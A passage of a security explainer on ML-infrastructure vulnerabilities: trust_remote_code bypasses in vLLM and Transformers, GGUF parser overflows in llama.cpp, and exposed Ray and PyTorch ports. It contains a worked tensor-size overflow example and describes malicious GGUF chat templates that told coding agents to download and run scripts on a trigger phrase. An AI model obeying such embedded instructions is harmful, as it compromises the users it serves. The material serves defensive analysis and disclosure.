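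CVE-2026-27893 survived both repairs because it was in different code. vLLM has a separate file for each type of model it supports, and the files for Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5 each load another component to handle images. According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), both files hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` when loading that component, which overrode the operator's setting. The advisory's remedy is to pass on the operator's setting and stop with a clear error if the component needs code that the operator has refused. Version 0.18.0 fixed the flaw.

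CVE-2026-4944 is almost certainly a second record of the same flaw, so a company whose scanner reports both needs only one upgrade. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes the same fixed value in the same two models, and Lutra Security's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026) names the same two files. The bug-report site huntr reserved the number on 26 March 2026, a day before the other record appeared, and published its record two months later.

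Red Hat writes that the flaw mainly affects installations that load those two models. But operators who never use Nemotron or Kimi may still be exposed, because the attacker writes the configuration file that specifies the model's type. The attacker could presumably declare either type in a repository labeled as a plant model.

### Two ways around it in Transformers

LightGlue, a model that matches points between two pictures, contains another model, and its configuration includes settings for that inner model. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) reports that when a user loaded a LightGlue model with `trust_remote_code=False`, Transformers read a value for the same setting from the downloaded `config.json` and used that value when it loaded the inner configuration. The model's author could therefore grant the permission that the user had refused. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists version 5.5.0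 as the fix. Severity scores range from 7.7 to 9.6 across databases.

CVE-2026-4372 involved a kind of code that the setting did not govern at all. A kernel, in this context, is a compiled routine that does one calculation quickly. Since March 2025, Transformers has been able to download kernels from Hugging Face as Python packages. Pluto Security's researchers found that a configuration file could choose the package:

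1. Transformers copied nearly every field in `config.json` into its own configuration object, including fields that its developers meant only for internal use.
2. One internal field named the kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates pieces of text to one another.
3. If the field's value looked like the name of a repository, Transformers downloaded the package from there and imported it.
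4. Importing the package ran its code. Nothing on this route checked `trust_remote_code`.

The developers had anticipated part of the danger. Transformers overwrote the public version of the field when it read a configuration and removed the internal version when it saved one. But it did not remove the internal version when reading a configuration, so a value set in a stranger's file stayed in place.

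Transformers 5.3.0 came out within ten days of the report and made two changes. The library now ignores two internal fields in configuration files, and it loads kernels from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection only if the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`. Pluto Security's researchers criticise the first change because a list of forbidden fields covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. They would prefer a list of permitted fields, but that would be hard to introduce because authors of custom models routinely add their own. The second change is more valuable because it still works if an attacker finds another way to name a kernel.

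OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026) lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security's researchers trace the flaw to version 4.56.0, released in August 2025. The flaw can be exploited only if the optional kernels package is installed. The researchers count about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions before the fix, while the kernels package had about 1.7 million in the same period, less than 1% as many. They argue that the machines with the package tend to be the valuable ones, such as company servers with graphics processors. That is plausible, but the Transformers download count is still a poor guide to how many machines an attacker could have entered.

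Users also had little reason to upgrade quickly. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in a list of routine kernel fixes, and the CVE record appeared 81 days after the new version. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

### A refusal that the model cannot override

All five flaws break the rule that an artefact must not be able to override a user's refusal to run its code. The setting's value must therefore come only from the user. The refusal must also cover every route by which a repository can supply code, including routes that developers add later.

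The kernel flaw is the hardest to fit under this rule. The documentation describes `trust_remote_code` as permission for custom models "defined on the Hub in their own modeling files", and a kernel is not a modelling file. Read literally, the documentation contains no promise that Transformers would refuse kernels. But the setting's name refers to remote code in general, and users had no reason to expect an ordinary load to run a stranger's package. Hugging Face's developers evidently agreed, since they put kernels under the same setting. Even without a promise, the CVE Program's advice on surprising, poorly documented defaults would support a CVE record.

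### Why these flaws keep coming back

A single call to load a model can trigger many others that load the configuration, tokenizer, image model and so on. The user chooses once whether to allow code from the repository, and the library's developers must pass that choice to every call.

Forgetting to pass the setting on is often harmless, because Transformers' public loading functions treat a missing value as False and a component that needs remote code fails to load. That failure may explain why somebody wrote True into the two vLLM files. With True, the models would have worked for everyone who tested them, and only a test with the setting at False would have shown the mistake.

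The other two vLLM flaws arose because its developers did not check the setting before calling code that imports modules. In most of Transformers, each loading routine has to check permission in a separate step before it fetches anything, so whoever writes a new routine can leave that step out. Putting the check inside the function that imports the code would be safer, because no caller could skip it. The kernel repair comes close to doing this.

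Maintainers who respond to individual reports tend to close only the reported routes, as vLLM's did. The lines behind CVE-2026-27893 contained the text `trust_remote_code=True`, so maintainers would have found them by searching the source code for that text after either earlier report. Maintainers could also keep a set of test repositories, one for each type of model, whose remote code only records that it ran. If a record appears when the setting is off, the library still has a route that lets remote code run.

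### Why maintainers accept these reports

vLLM's maintainers send users to PyTorch's security policy for advice on handling models, and that policy treats models as programs. Hugging Face's developers also warn about files from strangers. Either team could have answered that the victim should not have loaded the model.

The maintainers did not, because they had given users a way to refuse the repository's code. The advisory for CVE-2025-66448, as reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026), calls the flaw critical because it "breaks the documented `trust_remote_code` safety boundary". Applying the five questions gives the same result. The model's author chose the input, it arrived in a configuration file, and the maintainers had promised that no code from the repository would run. The user had left the protection on, yet the author gained control of a machine to which they could otherwise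 have supplied only numbers and settings.

Hugging Face's maintainers have been much less receptive to reports that do not involve the setting. Snyk's *transformers@5.2.0 vulnerabilities* lists seven reports of code execution through malicious files that the maintainers rejected, four of them explicitly because they were out of scope for the company's bug bounty programme. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw of this kind, in which converting a malicious checkpoint to Transformers' format could run text from the file as Python code.

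The rejections fit the policy, and if the conversion tool loads the checkpoint with unrestricted pickle, the file's author could run code anyway. Running text from a file as Python is still a bad way to read a setting, and it is worth fixing as an ordinary bug. Snyk rates all seven flaws as high severity and lists no fixed version for any of them.

### What the library still owes a user who agrees

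Suppose the plant model needs its author's Python code, and the company's developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. If that code steals passwords, Transformers has still worked as documented, as PyTorch does with `weights_only=False`. Hugging Face's *Loading models* tells users to be careful even though the hub scans for malware.

A popular repository can still contain malicious code, so popularity is not a reason to skip reading the code. Pluto Security's researchers cite Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a malicious repository that HiddenLayer exposed in 2026. It reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Its victims had to start a script themselves, which many cautious people would refuse to do, but setting `trust_remote_code=True` can let a repository's code run without that step.

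The library should still respect the limits of the developer's agreement. The developer agreed to run the code they had read, but the author can replace it the next day. By default, Transformers loads the latest version on the repository's main branch, so when the website next restarts, it could run code the developer has never read.

The remedy is *pinning*, which means telling the library to load one fixed version. Transformers has a `revision` argument for this, which accepts a branch or tag name, but the repository's author can later attach either name to different files. A commit hash is safer because it identifies one exact state of the repository. Hugging Face's developers recommend pinning for custom models, and their example uses a hash. The library must then load exactly the version the user named. If it fetched a newer one, that would be a vulnerability, even though the user had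 agreed to run remote code.

Pinning does not make the code safer than it was when the developer read it. A hash covers only one repository, so if the `auto_map` names a second repository, the developer has to read and pin the code there too, or copy it into a repository the company controls. The code may also download something else when it runs, which pinning does not prevent.

A user who agrees to run code from one repository should not end up running code from another. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a weakness that could allow this, CVE-2026-80047. A repository can include a Python file that changes how a model generates text. Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 saved this file to the user's disk before asking for permission, and left it there if the user said no. They did not run it without permission. But CERT/CC, which coordinates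 vulnerability reports, warns that the leftover file might run if a later load uses the same folder and the user trusts that load. There was no fix at first, but by 24 September, Kemerer (2026), who wrote the notice, was recommending an update to the latest version of Transformers.

The developer's agreement also covers only the model's author, so the maintainers' promises about visitors' photographs still hold. But if a photograph triggers a fault in the Python code from the repository, the company has to get a fix from the model's author or write one. Because the company pinned the old version, it won't receive the author's fix until somebody reads the new code and changes the hash.

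## Data-only model files and faulty parsers

The plant company can avoid most of the dangers described so far by refusing remote code and choosing a model file that holds only numbers and text. Its safety then depends on the *parser*, the part of a library that reads a file and interprets its bytes. A pickle parser is designed to call the functions named in a file. A parser for numbers and text doesn't need to call any, so a hostile file can take over the machine only through a programming mistake.

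GGUF and safetensors are the best-known data-only model formats. llama.cpp's GGUF parser is written in C++, so its programmers must make sure that every read and write stays inside the right piece of memory. Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All all run models with llama.cpp, as Cyera points out, so many people depend on this parser without having heard of it.

### How a false size corrupts memory

A GGUF file starts with a header that first gives the format's version and the number of tensors and settings. The settings come next, including the architecture's name and the vocabulary. The header then lists each tensor's name, its dimensions (up to four), its number type and where its values begin. The values follow the header and take up nearly all of the file.

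The library must reserve memory before reading a tensor's values, so it multiplies the declared dimensions by the number of bytes per value. The result must fit in a fixed-size integer. An unsigned 32-bit integer can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295, after which it starts again at zero.

Suppose a program uses such a counter, and a hostile file declares a tensor with 16,385 rows of 65,536 numbers, at 4 bytes each:

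1. One row needs 65,536 × 4 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB.
2. All the rows need 16,385 × 262,144 = 4,295,229,440 bytes, which is 262,144 more than the 4,294,967,296 at which the counter returns to zero.
3. The counter therefore shows 262,144, and the program reserves that much memory, exactly enough for one row.
4. The program copies the values row by row. The second row lands in memory that belongs to something else.

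A file with only two rows of real values, or 512 KiB, is enough to put a full row of the attacker's choosing outside the reserved memory. Comparing the tensor's size with the file's length does not prevent this if the program uses the miscalculated size, because 256 KiB is less than the file's length.

The program would prevent the attack if it divided the counter's maximum by the row size, 262,144, and refused any tensor with more rows than the counter can handle. The result is just under 16,384, so the program should refuse any tensor with more than 16,383 rows of that size.

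Current machines normally use 64-bit counters, which return to zero at about 18.4 exabytes. A file's header can declare a model larger than that, even though no real model is. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a llama.cpp function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes and, for certain dimensions, returned "4MB instead of Exabytes". When llama.cpp processed such a tensor, it wrote past the end of the memory it had allocated. Build b7824 fixed the flaw.

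### The same mistake in several places

Neil Archibald reported memory errors in the GGUF parser in January 2024, when the format was less than six months old. Willison quotes his finding that the library "performs insufficient validation on the input file" in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*. The maintainers had patches ready within a week. Debian, which distributes llama.cpp, lists five other records from 2024 for overflows in the GGUF code.

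CVE-2025-49847 affected the code that loads a model's vocabulary. Debian's *llama.cpp: CVE-2025-49847* (2025) explains that llama.cpp converted the length of a token, one entry in the vocabulary, to a signed 32-bit number before checking that the token would fit in the buffer. The conversion turns a length of 3 billion into about −1.3 billion. A negative length is smaller than any buffer size, so the check passed and llama.cpp copied the whole token into a buffer too small for it.

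CVE-2025-53630, an overflow in the function that reads the header, followed a month later. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), published eight months after the original record, describes another overflow in the same function and notes that the earlier fix "overlooked some areas". The second overflow let an attacker use a file to write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end of the reserved memory.

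The people who score these flaws again disagree about whether loading a file is a user's action. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) lists a score of 8.9, on the assumption that no user action is needed, while OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) lists 7.8, on the assumption that a user must act. Debian's security team filed both 2025 flaws as "grave", a level that includes security holes giving access to users' accounts. It filed the n_discard flaw in llama.cpp's server two levels lower, as "important". The team evidently does not regard a hostile model file as purely the user's problem.

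### Files that only crash the program

A correct size calculation can also lead to a crash. *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, an undated report posted on Hugging Face, describes a 96-byte GGUF file that declares a tensor of 500 billion numbers. llama.cpp correctly calculates that the tensor needs 2 TB and tries to allocate that much memory. When the allocation fails, llama.cpp aborts the whole process, and the application around it cannot catch the failure.

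This matters mainly to companies that load customers' models in a shared process. The reporter acknowledges that maintainers may give it lower priority than memory corruption, or even see it as deliberate defensive behaviour.

The difference is not always clear from a CVE score. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) describes another point in the GGUF reader where a failed check stops the program. Its score of 7.5 is based on a severe loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability, but a crash affects availability, not confidentiality.

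In May 2026, a message to oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security, reported six more flaws. *Security Advisory* (2026) credits the discovery to Hermes Agent, an AI agent from the company Nous Research, and gives the same date for discovery and publication. It has no CVE numbers and rates one flaw critical, two high and three medium.

The critical rating looks too high. The flaw concerns a setting that controls how much padding the parser skips, and a huge value can send the parser past the end of the file. The advisory warns of leaked file contents, but the attacker wrote the file and already knows what it contains. The demonstration shows only the jump, with no out-of-bounds memory read or write. The finding about the project's Python reader is more convincing. Unlike the C++ parser, the reader sets no limit on a tensor's number of dimensions, so one malformed entry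 could make it try to read about 32 GiB. That is a real defect, but it would probably only exhaust the machine's memory.

### Cyera's audit

Cyera's researchers, Vladimir Tokarev and Ofek Itach, published a more thorough audit on 7 August 2026. They concentrated on three boundaries:

- On Android, an app's Java or Kotlin code holds references to objects that llama.cpp manages. One part of the app can release an object while another is still using it.
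- In the server, a web request can still be running when the program unloads an idle model to save memory.
- In a GGUF file, the header supplies the sizes that llama.cpp uses to reserve memory and decide how far to read.

The ten findings cover much more than file parsing. At least four appear to affect the sample code for Android. In one of these, a malicious model file can crash the app, according to Red Hat's *llama.cpp* (2026). Others involve function arguments, saved program state or the server. Three of the ten have CVE numbers outside the range given in Cyera's summary, so a search for that range alone would miss them.

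The disclosure took more than a year and ended without agreement between Cyera and llama.cpp's maintainers. Cyera's first report, in July 2025, described an overflow in a function that prepares a batch of text for the model. The maintainers closed it in January 2026 without a fix. Two days later Cyera submitted its Android findings, and the maintainers closed them the same day, having replaced the sample code three weeks earlier. Cyera reported the server flaws around April, and the maintainers closed that report without a fix too.

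Some of these decisions are better than others. The batch function receives its sizes from the developer, so the maintainers could reasonably regard a bad size as the developer's mistake. The Android code had already been replaced, although Cyera considers the replacement only a partial fix. The server flaws are harder to dismiss because a stranger can send the requests that trigger them. They affect only servers that unload idle models, and Cyera did not gain full control of one. But in about one in 100 attempts, its researchers made the server read from an address they had chosen, which is more serious than a crash.

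Cyera had also asked MITRE for CVE numbers in October 2025 and never received them. VulnCheck, a security company that can issue CVE records, reserved the numbers on 7 May 2026. Five of the ten flaws were still unpatched when Cyera checked again on 1 June, and Cyera later published its own patches for those five.

### What llama.cpp's maintainers promise

The older llama.cpp policy did not list the code it covered. The maintainers asked for private reports of any vulnerability but excluded every topic in their advice on using llama.cpp securely. On 11 January 2026 they merged a change titled *security: narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability*, and a second one that specified the exclusions for the server.

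The maintainer who wrote the changes explained the second one in *security: make it clear about subtopics in server*. Many people run the server and its web page on their own computer, like a desktop application. The maintainer wanted the security programme to cover servers open to the public network, where the n_discard flaw mattered, and to exclude reports about features meant only for private use. One such feature was a planned connection to outside tools, which would start other programs on the user's machine.

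The result is a list of folders. Several flaws that begin with a model file fall in different places on it.

| Folder | What it does with a model file | Known flaw | On the January 2026 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **`ggml`** | Reads the header and calculates sizes | CVE-2025-53630, CVE-2026-33298 | Yes |
| **`src`** | Loads the vocabulary | CVE-2025-49847 | Yes |
| **`gguf-py`** | Reads GGUF files in Python | No limit on dimensions | Yes |
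| **`common`** | Interprets the chat template | A crash reported in August 2026 | No |

Directly below the list in llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, the maintainers repeat that none of the topics in their advice are vulnerabilities. The first of those topics is untrusted models, so a maintainer could reject any report about a malicious GGUF file.

A reporter could answer that the list names the parsing code, which would make little sense if hostile files did not count. `gguf-py` mainly reads and writes GGUF files, so if the maintainers trust every file, hardly any attack on that folder would count. The advice on untrusted models also refers to protecting the system from "potentially malicious code", which describes a model that contains a program better than one that exploits a multiplication error.

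The reporter's reading is better. The maintainers discussed the change in terms of the server and did not suggest that they wanted to stop defending the parser. They also fixed CVE-2026-27940 in build b8146, after the new policy was in place. Still, adding a sentence to the policy about memory corruption in the parser would settle the question.

Researchers may no longer be able to report such flaws to llama.cpp in private. The report about the 96-byte file calls the project's private disclosure programme "currently disabled" and quotes the project as telling people that "Emails will be ignored" and that they should submit patches publicly. Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, mentions reporting a flaw publicly in July because the project's instructions asked for it. But that flaw was in the web interface, and the January policy had already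 directed such flaws to public issues, so the evidence that the programme has closed is a single undated quotation.

If the quotation is accurate, attackers can now learn of a parser flaw as soon as the maintainers do. The flaw would still be a vulnerability, but users would have less time to protect themselves.

### What safetensors does differently

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle so that users could safely read files from strangers. The format is simpler than GGUF. The first eight bytes give the header's length, the header lists each tensor's type, shape and position in JSON, and the tensor values fill the rest of the file.

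The official library refuses a header larger than 100 MB. It checks each multiplication for overflow, and the result must match the number of bytes the tensor occupies in the file. Tensors may not overlap or leave gaps, and the last one must end where the file ends. In the worked example, the library would stop at the overflow before anything relied on the false size.

The library is also written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. If a programmer forgets a check, the program will usually stop with an error instead of writing outside its memory. Rust lets programmers switch off this protection in marked sections of code, so the language alone does not prove that a library is safe.

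In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid the security company Trail of Bits to audit safetensors. The auditors found no critical flaw that let a file run code, but they found imprecise wording in the format's specification and missing checks that allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once. Such a file can look harmless to a scanner that reads it as one format but do damage in a program that reads it as the other. The developers fixed both problems.

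The audit is strong evidence for a small library, but it is now three years old and does not cover other programs that read safetensors files with their own code. The safetensors format is also simpler to parse because it stores only tensors and a little descriptive text, while a GGUF file also contains the vocabulary and everything else needed to run the model. A safetensors model keeps those parts in separate files, such as the `config.json` that attackers used to bypass the block on remote code in Transformers. Other parsers must handle that complexity, although a bug in one of them need not make reading the weights unsafe.

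### Chat templates

The chat template in a GGUF file is a small program rather than pure data. It uses conditions and loops to format a conversation for the model, and llama.cpp interprets it for each prompt. The template language is far more limited than Python, and a template normally outputs just text, but its author can add instructions that the user never sees.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. In two of them, from an account called Mir2k, the attacker had added a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer after the last tensor in the file. Programs that run models never read that part of the file.

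That program was harmless as long as nobody started it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the attacker changed the template on 26 November so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run the hidden program. The other three models targeted coding agents that can run commands. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template instructed the agent to download and run a script.

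The title's "victims" is too strong, because downloading a model is not the same as being infected by it. Copies of the two Mir2k models, which account for 1,946 of the downloads, also lacked the trigger before 26 November. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but an identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama, with 173 downloads.

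llama.cpp worked correctly in this attack. It read the file without corrupting memory, and the template produced text, as templates should. The harm came when a person or an agent ran the command. This resembles prompt injection, except that the hostile text came with the model, and the defence is the same: an agent should not be able to run commands unchecked. A parser as strict as the one for safetensors would have refused the two Mir2k files because of the extra bytes after the last tensor, but it could not have judged whether a template was honest.

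The code that interprets templates can also have ordinary parser bugs. Red Hat (2026) records one that lets a malformed template stop llama.cpp, and notes that the project had not responded to a report. The code is in the `common` folder, which is missing from the January list. Anyone who found memory corruption there and followed that policy would have to describe it in a public issue, even though the template arrives in the same file as the header that the maintainers defend.

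### Whether volunteers owe a safe parser

The fourth of the five questions, about what the attacker gains, supports the view that a data parser has no excuse for memory corruption. A GGUF file contains only numbers, text and a template, so a memory error may be the only way for its author to take control of the machine. The maintainers of quant.cpp, another program that reads GGUF files, accept this view. They write in their *Security Policy* that the program "processes untrusted model files" and list the parser among the parts an attacker might target. They have published no security advisories, so it is hard to tell how well they follow this policy.

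Speed is a poor reason to omit checks on a model file's header. Even a large model usually has no more than a few thousand tensors, and checking their dimensions takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to load gigabytes of values. llama.cpp does its arithmetic in C and C++ for speed, but the code that reads the header does not need to be as fast.

The volunteers have a better argument, which is that code well outside the parser uses values from the file. The vocabulary flaw appeared when llama.cpp copied a token, and the function behind CVE-2026-33298 calculates sizes for other parts of the library. To make the parser reject every dangerous value, the volunteers would have to know every assumption in the code that runs after it. That code also changes constantly. llama.cpp's build number rose by more than 5,700 between the repair of CVE-2025-49847 and the newest flaw in Debian's list. A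 small team cannot guarantee that none of those changes introduced another overflow.

But maintainers can defend an input without such a guarantee. Image decoders have had memory errors for decades, and their maintainers still treat each one as a vulnerability. llama.cpp's maintainers could make the same commitment for GGUF files by agreeing to accept reports, fix flaws and tell users which version to install, as they have mostly done already for memory corruption.

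The fifth question is less favourable to users, since the policy tells them to always sandbox untrusted models. Somebody who builds directly on llama.cpp has little excuse for missing that advice, but somebody who picks a model from a menu in LM Studio has probably never seen it. Because so many people use the parser through other products, memory corruption in it should count as llama.cpp's vulnerability even when the victim had no sandbox. If a file merely crashes the program, it seems fair to let the volunteers treat the crash as an ordinary bug and to expect companies that load strangers' models to run each one in its own process.

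## Servers, clusters and caches

A model file gets into a program because somebody chose to load it. An attacker can also get data into a program through a *port*, a numbered address at which the program accepts network connections, or by writing to a directory that the program reads. These attacks need no action from the user, whose main protection is to block untrusted access to the port or directory.

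### Why machines in a cluster take orders from each other

Machines that share a job first have to find each other, and PyTorch provides a small shared table, TCPStore, for this. They then exchange results throughout the job. PyTorch's remote procedure call (RPC) tools also let one machine send another a Python function, which the receiver rebuilds from its stored form and runs.

PyTorch's and TensorFlow's maintainers both say they left out authorization and encryption "for performance reasons", so the libraries accept such work from anyone. This is convincing for encryption, which takes some computation on every byte, but less so for authorization, since a machine could check a password once, when a connection opens. That check adds little, though, if all the machines belong to one owner and nobody else can reach them.

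Ray, which vLLM can use to spread its work over a cluster, goes further because its purpose is to run any code on any machine. Ray's *Security* guide states that Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it" and that isolation has to come from outside the cluster. Anyone who can reach the web dashboard, the Jobs service or the Ray Client interface controls every machine. Ray also does not isolate jobs within a cluster from each other, so two teams that distrust each other need separate clusters.

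vLLM's maintainers therefore treat a whole Ray cluster as a single trust domain, in which anyone who can run code counts as the equal of the main server process. An operator who wants to keep a password off the workers has to add its name to a list of exclusions, and a new password goes to every worker until somebody remembers to list it.

All these maintainers make the user responsible for securing the network. This position is harder to defend than the one on pickle files, because a stranger who reaches an open port gains control of a machine that was previously closed to them. This can be called expected behaviour only because the maintainers never promised to protect against strangers and the user ignored a stated limit.

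### Three records for one PyTorch feature

Researchers have obtained at least three CVE records for the fact that PyTorch's distributed tools run what they receive.

| Record | Published | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CVE-2024-5480** | 6 June 2024 | A worker can make the main machine run any function, including Python's `eval` | Withdrawn on 1 October 2024 |
| **CVE-2024-48063** | 29 October 2024 | RemoteModule, another distributed tool, deserializes hostile data | Published, but marked as disputed |
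| **CVE-2024-7804** | 20 March 2025 | The RPC tools deserialize functions without checking them | Rejected on 1 April 2025 |

OSV's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024) gives the first withdrawal date. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) shows that the third record, issued by huntr, was rejected. GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) states that the advisory "describes known functionality of PyTorch". MITRE's *CVE-2024-48063* (2024) gives almost the same reason for the dispute over the second record, which remains in the catalogue.

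The withdrawals seem right, since PyTorch's policy describes this behaviour openly, but they did not end the confusion. In May 2026 GitLab's page still showed a score of 9.8 and a message that no solution was available. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user reports that a security scanner flagged the RPC tools in PyTorch 2.2.2. The user upgraded to 2.4.1, but the alert stayed. No upgrade could have removed the alert, because PyTorch's developers did not intend to change the behaviour. The user needed to know whether the program used the distributed tools at all and, if so, who could reach their ports.

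### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

CVE-2023-48022 covers Ray's Jobs service, which ran programs for anyone who could connect to it. Ray's maintainers disputed the record on the same ground as PyTorch's. They said Ray is not intended for use outside a "strictly-controlled network environment", but many users ran it on the open internet.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe two waves of attacks on these users. Both researchers work for the security company Oligo, which saw attackers using the flaw in late 2023 and made the first campaign public in March 2024. By then attackers had taken over thousands of servers, where they mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and copied data. Oligo found the second campaign, by different attackers, in early November 2025, and thinks it may have begun in September 2024. It worked roughly like this:

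1. The attackers sent a small job to many Ray addresses. The job told the machine to contact a website they were watching, so vulnerable servers identified themselves.
2. A second job counted the cluster's processors and graphics chips.
3. The attackers then used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in the cluster.
4. The program mined cryptocurrency with about 60% of the processors, low enough to avoid attention, and shut down rival miners.

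Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". The attackers kept their files on GitLab until it removed their account on 5 November, and had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub took down their repository a week later, they opened another the same day.

Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The number of victims must be much smaller, because some of the servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised. But the first campaign alone shows that a warning in the documentation had not kept Ray clusters off the internet.

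Ray's developers have since changed the software as well as the advice. Saglam (2025), who works for Ray's developer, Anyscale, announced in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that a cluster could now require a token, a shared secret that works like a password, with every request. The feature arrived in version 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025 but was off by default, and VulnCheck issued a new record, CVE-2025-34351, for that default the same day. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* shows that VulnCheck withdrew the record six days later at MITRE's request, because the default did not violate any guarantee in Ray's security model. The record also overlapped with the one from 2023.

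The default is still changing. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns tokens on for clusters that a script starts on its own machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. From then on, a cluster without a token will not start unless the user has opted out. In August 2026, more than two and a half years after the first attacks, Anyscale still described the feature as optional.

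A Ray cluster that uses tokens still needs a private network. All machines in the cluster share one token, which never expires, and Ray sends it as plain text unless the user adds encryption. Anyone who obtains the token can run any code on the cluster.

Ray's developers do accept some reports about strangers who run code through the dashboard. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes an attack on developers who ran Ray only on their own laptops. Ray tried to block web pages by refusing any request labelled as coming from a browser, but a page in Firefox or Safari can change that label. A malicious page or advertisement could run commands on the laptop by changing the label and tricking the browser into treating the attacker's website and the local Ray program as the same site. Ray 2.52.0 replaced the check. On 17 August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity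 agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

Unlike in CVE-2023-48022, these developers had not exposed Ray to anyone. Ray also had a protection against web pages, but it failed. Its replacement also had a gap. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27482*, the dashboard blocked browser requests that create or change things but not those that delete them, so a web page that could reach the dashboard could delete jobs or shut down a service.

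Companies that provide the machines can take over part of the user's duty. For example, Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0 automatically applies network isolation to every Ray cluster a customer creates. This probably protects more people than another warning would, because it also covers customers who don't read warnings.

### A flaw behind llama.cpp's warning

llama.cpp can also split a model across machines, through a component called the RPC backend. Its maintainers warn against exposing this backend to an untrusted network, much as PyTorch's do. Even so, flaws in it get CVE records and repairs. cvelogic, a site that collects vulnerability records, lists three from August 2024, one of them with the maximum score of 10, and another from 1 April 2026.

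The 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-34159, has a severity score of 9.8. When one machine sends another a description of a tensor, the message includes a field identifying the block of memory, or buffer, that the tensor belongs to. If that field contained zero, the backend skipped every check on the tensor's limits, and anyone who could connect could read and write the program's memory. Other messages revealed memory addresses, which operating systems normally randomise to make attacks harder. With those addresses, an attacker could run code. Build b8492 fixed the flaw.

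PyTorch's RPC tools are designed to run functions that others send, so an intruder who runs one has not bypassed any protection. llama.cpp's backend is only meant to store tensors and perform a fixed set of calculations on them. An intruder who used it as intended could steal computing time or interfere with the model, but could not start other programs. The missing check let intruders start them, so the flaw meets the test of what the attacker gains.

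Even a user who heeded the warning could be attacked, because an attacker may already control one computer on an otherwise private network and could use the flaw to take over another. The warning is a poor reason to omit a check on a tensor's limits, even if it is a fair reason for the backend to have no password. llama.cpp's maintainers evidently agree, since they fixed the flaw.

### A port that nobody asked for

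Users can isolate a port only if they know it is open. A computer usually has several network interfaces. Only programs on the same computer can reach the loopback interface, while other interfaces may connect the computer to an office network or the internet. A program can listen on one interface or on all of them.

vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed tools even when the whole model runs on a single machine. In some configurations this starts a TCPStore, which by default listens on every interface. vLLM's maintainers warn that any computer able to reach the machine may then be able to connect. If the plant company rents one server and starts vLLM on it, expecting to open one port for its website, it may open a second port that asks for no password.

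An operator who tried to prevent this could fail, because vLLM did not restrict an interface to the private address the operator had chosen. MITRE's *CVE-2025-47277* explains that PyTorch used that address only when connecting to the store and let the store listen on all network interfaces. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-47277*, PyTorch's developers received a private report and replied that the behaviour was intentional. vLLM's developers then worked around it in version 0.8.5 by forcing the store onto the chosen address. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates the flaw moderate instead of critical, partly because an attacker can use it only in certain setups. Red Hat's own products put vLLM on an isolated network by default.

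vLLM's developers have also opened a port too widely themselves. OSV's *GHSA-9f8f-2vmf-885j* (2025) describes a socket, or connection point, that the main machine of a multi-machine vLLM deployment opened on all interfaces. The title calls this "data exposure", although the score of 7.5 counts only a loss of availability.

The maintainers now advise operators to use a firewall to block every incoming connection except those to the web server's port. This is good advice, partly because it also covers any port that a later version might open. But someone who runs vLLM on one machine has little reason to read a chapter about clusters, and they have not removed any protection. vLLM's developers chose to use PyTorch's store, and their fix in 0.8.5 shows that a program can control where it listens. The unexpected behaviour therefore seems more their responsibility than the user's, even though it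 comes from PyTorch.

A visitor can use vLLM to reach the internal network despite a firewall at its edge. A request can include the URL of an image for vLLM to download, and that URL may point to an internal service, such as the one a cloud provider uses to give credentials to its customers' machines. Operators can limit downloads to named websites with the option `--allowed-media-domains`. They should also turn off redirects, because an approved site could redirect vLLM to a forbidden address.

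### What vLLM's API key protects

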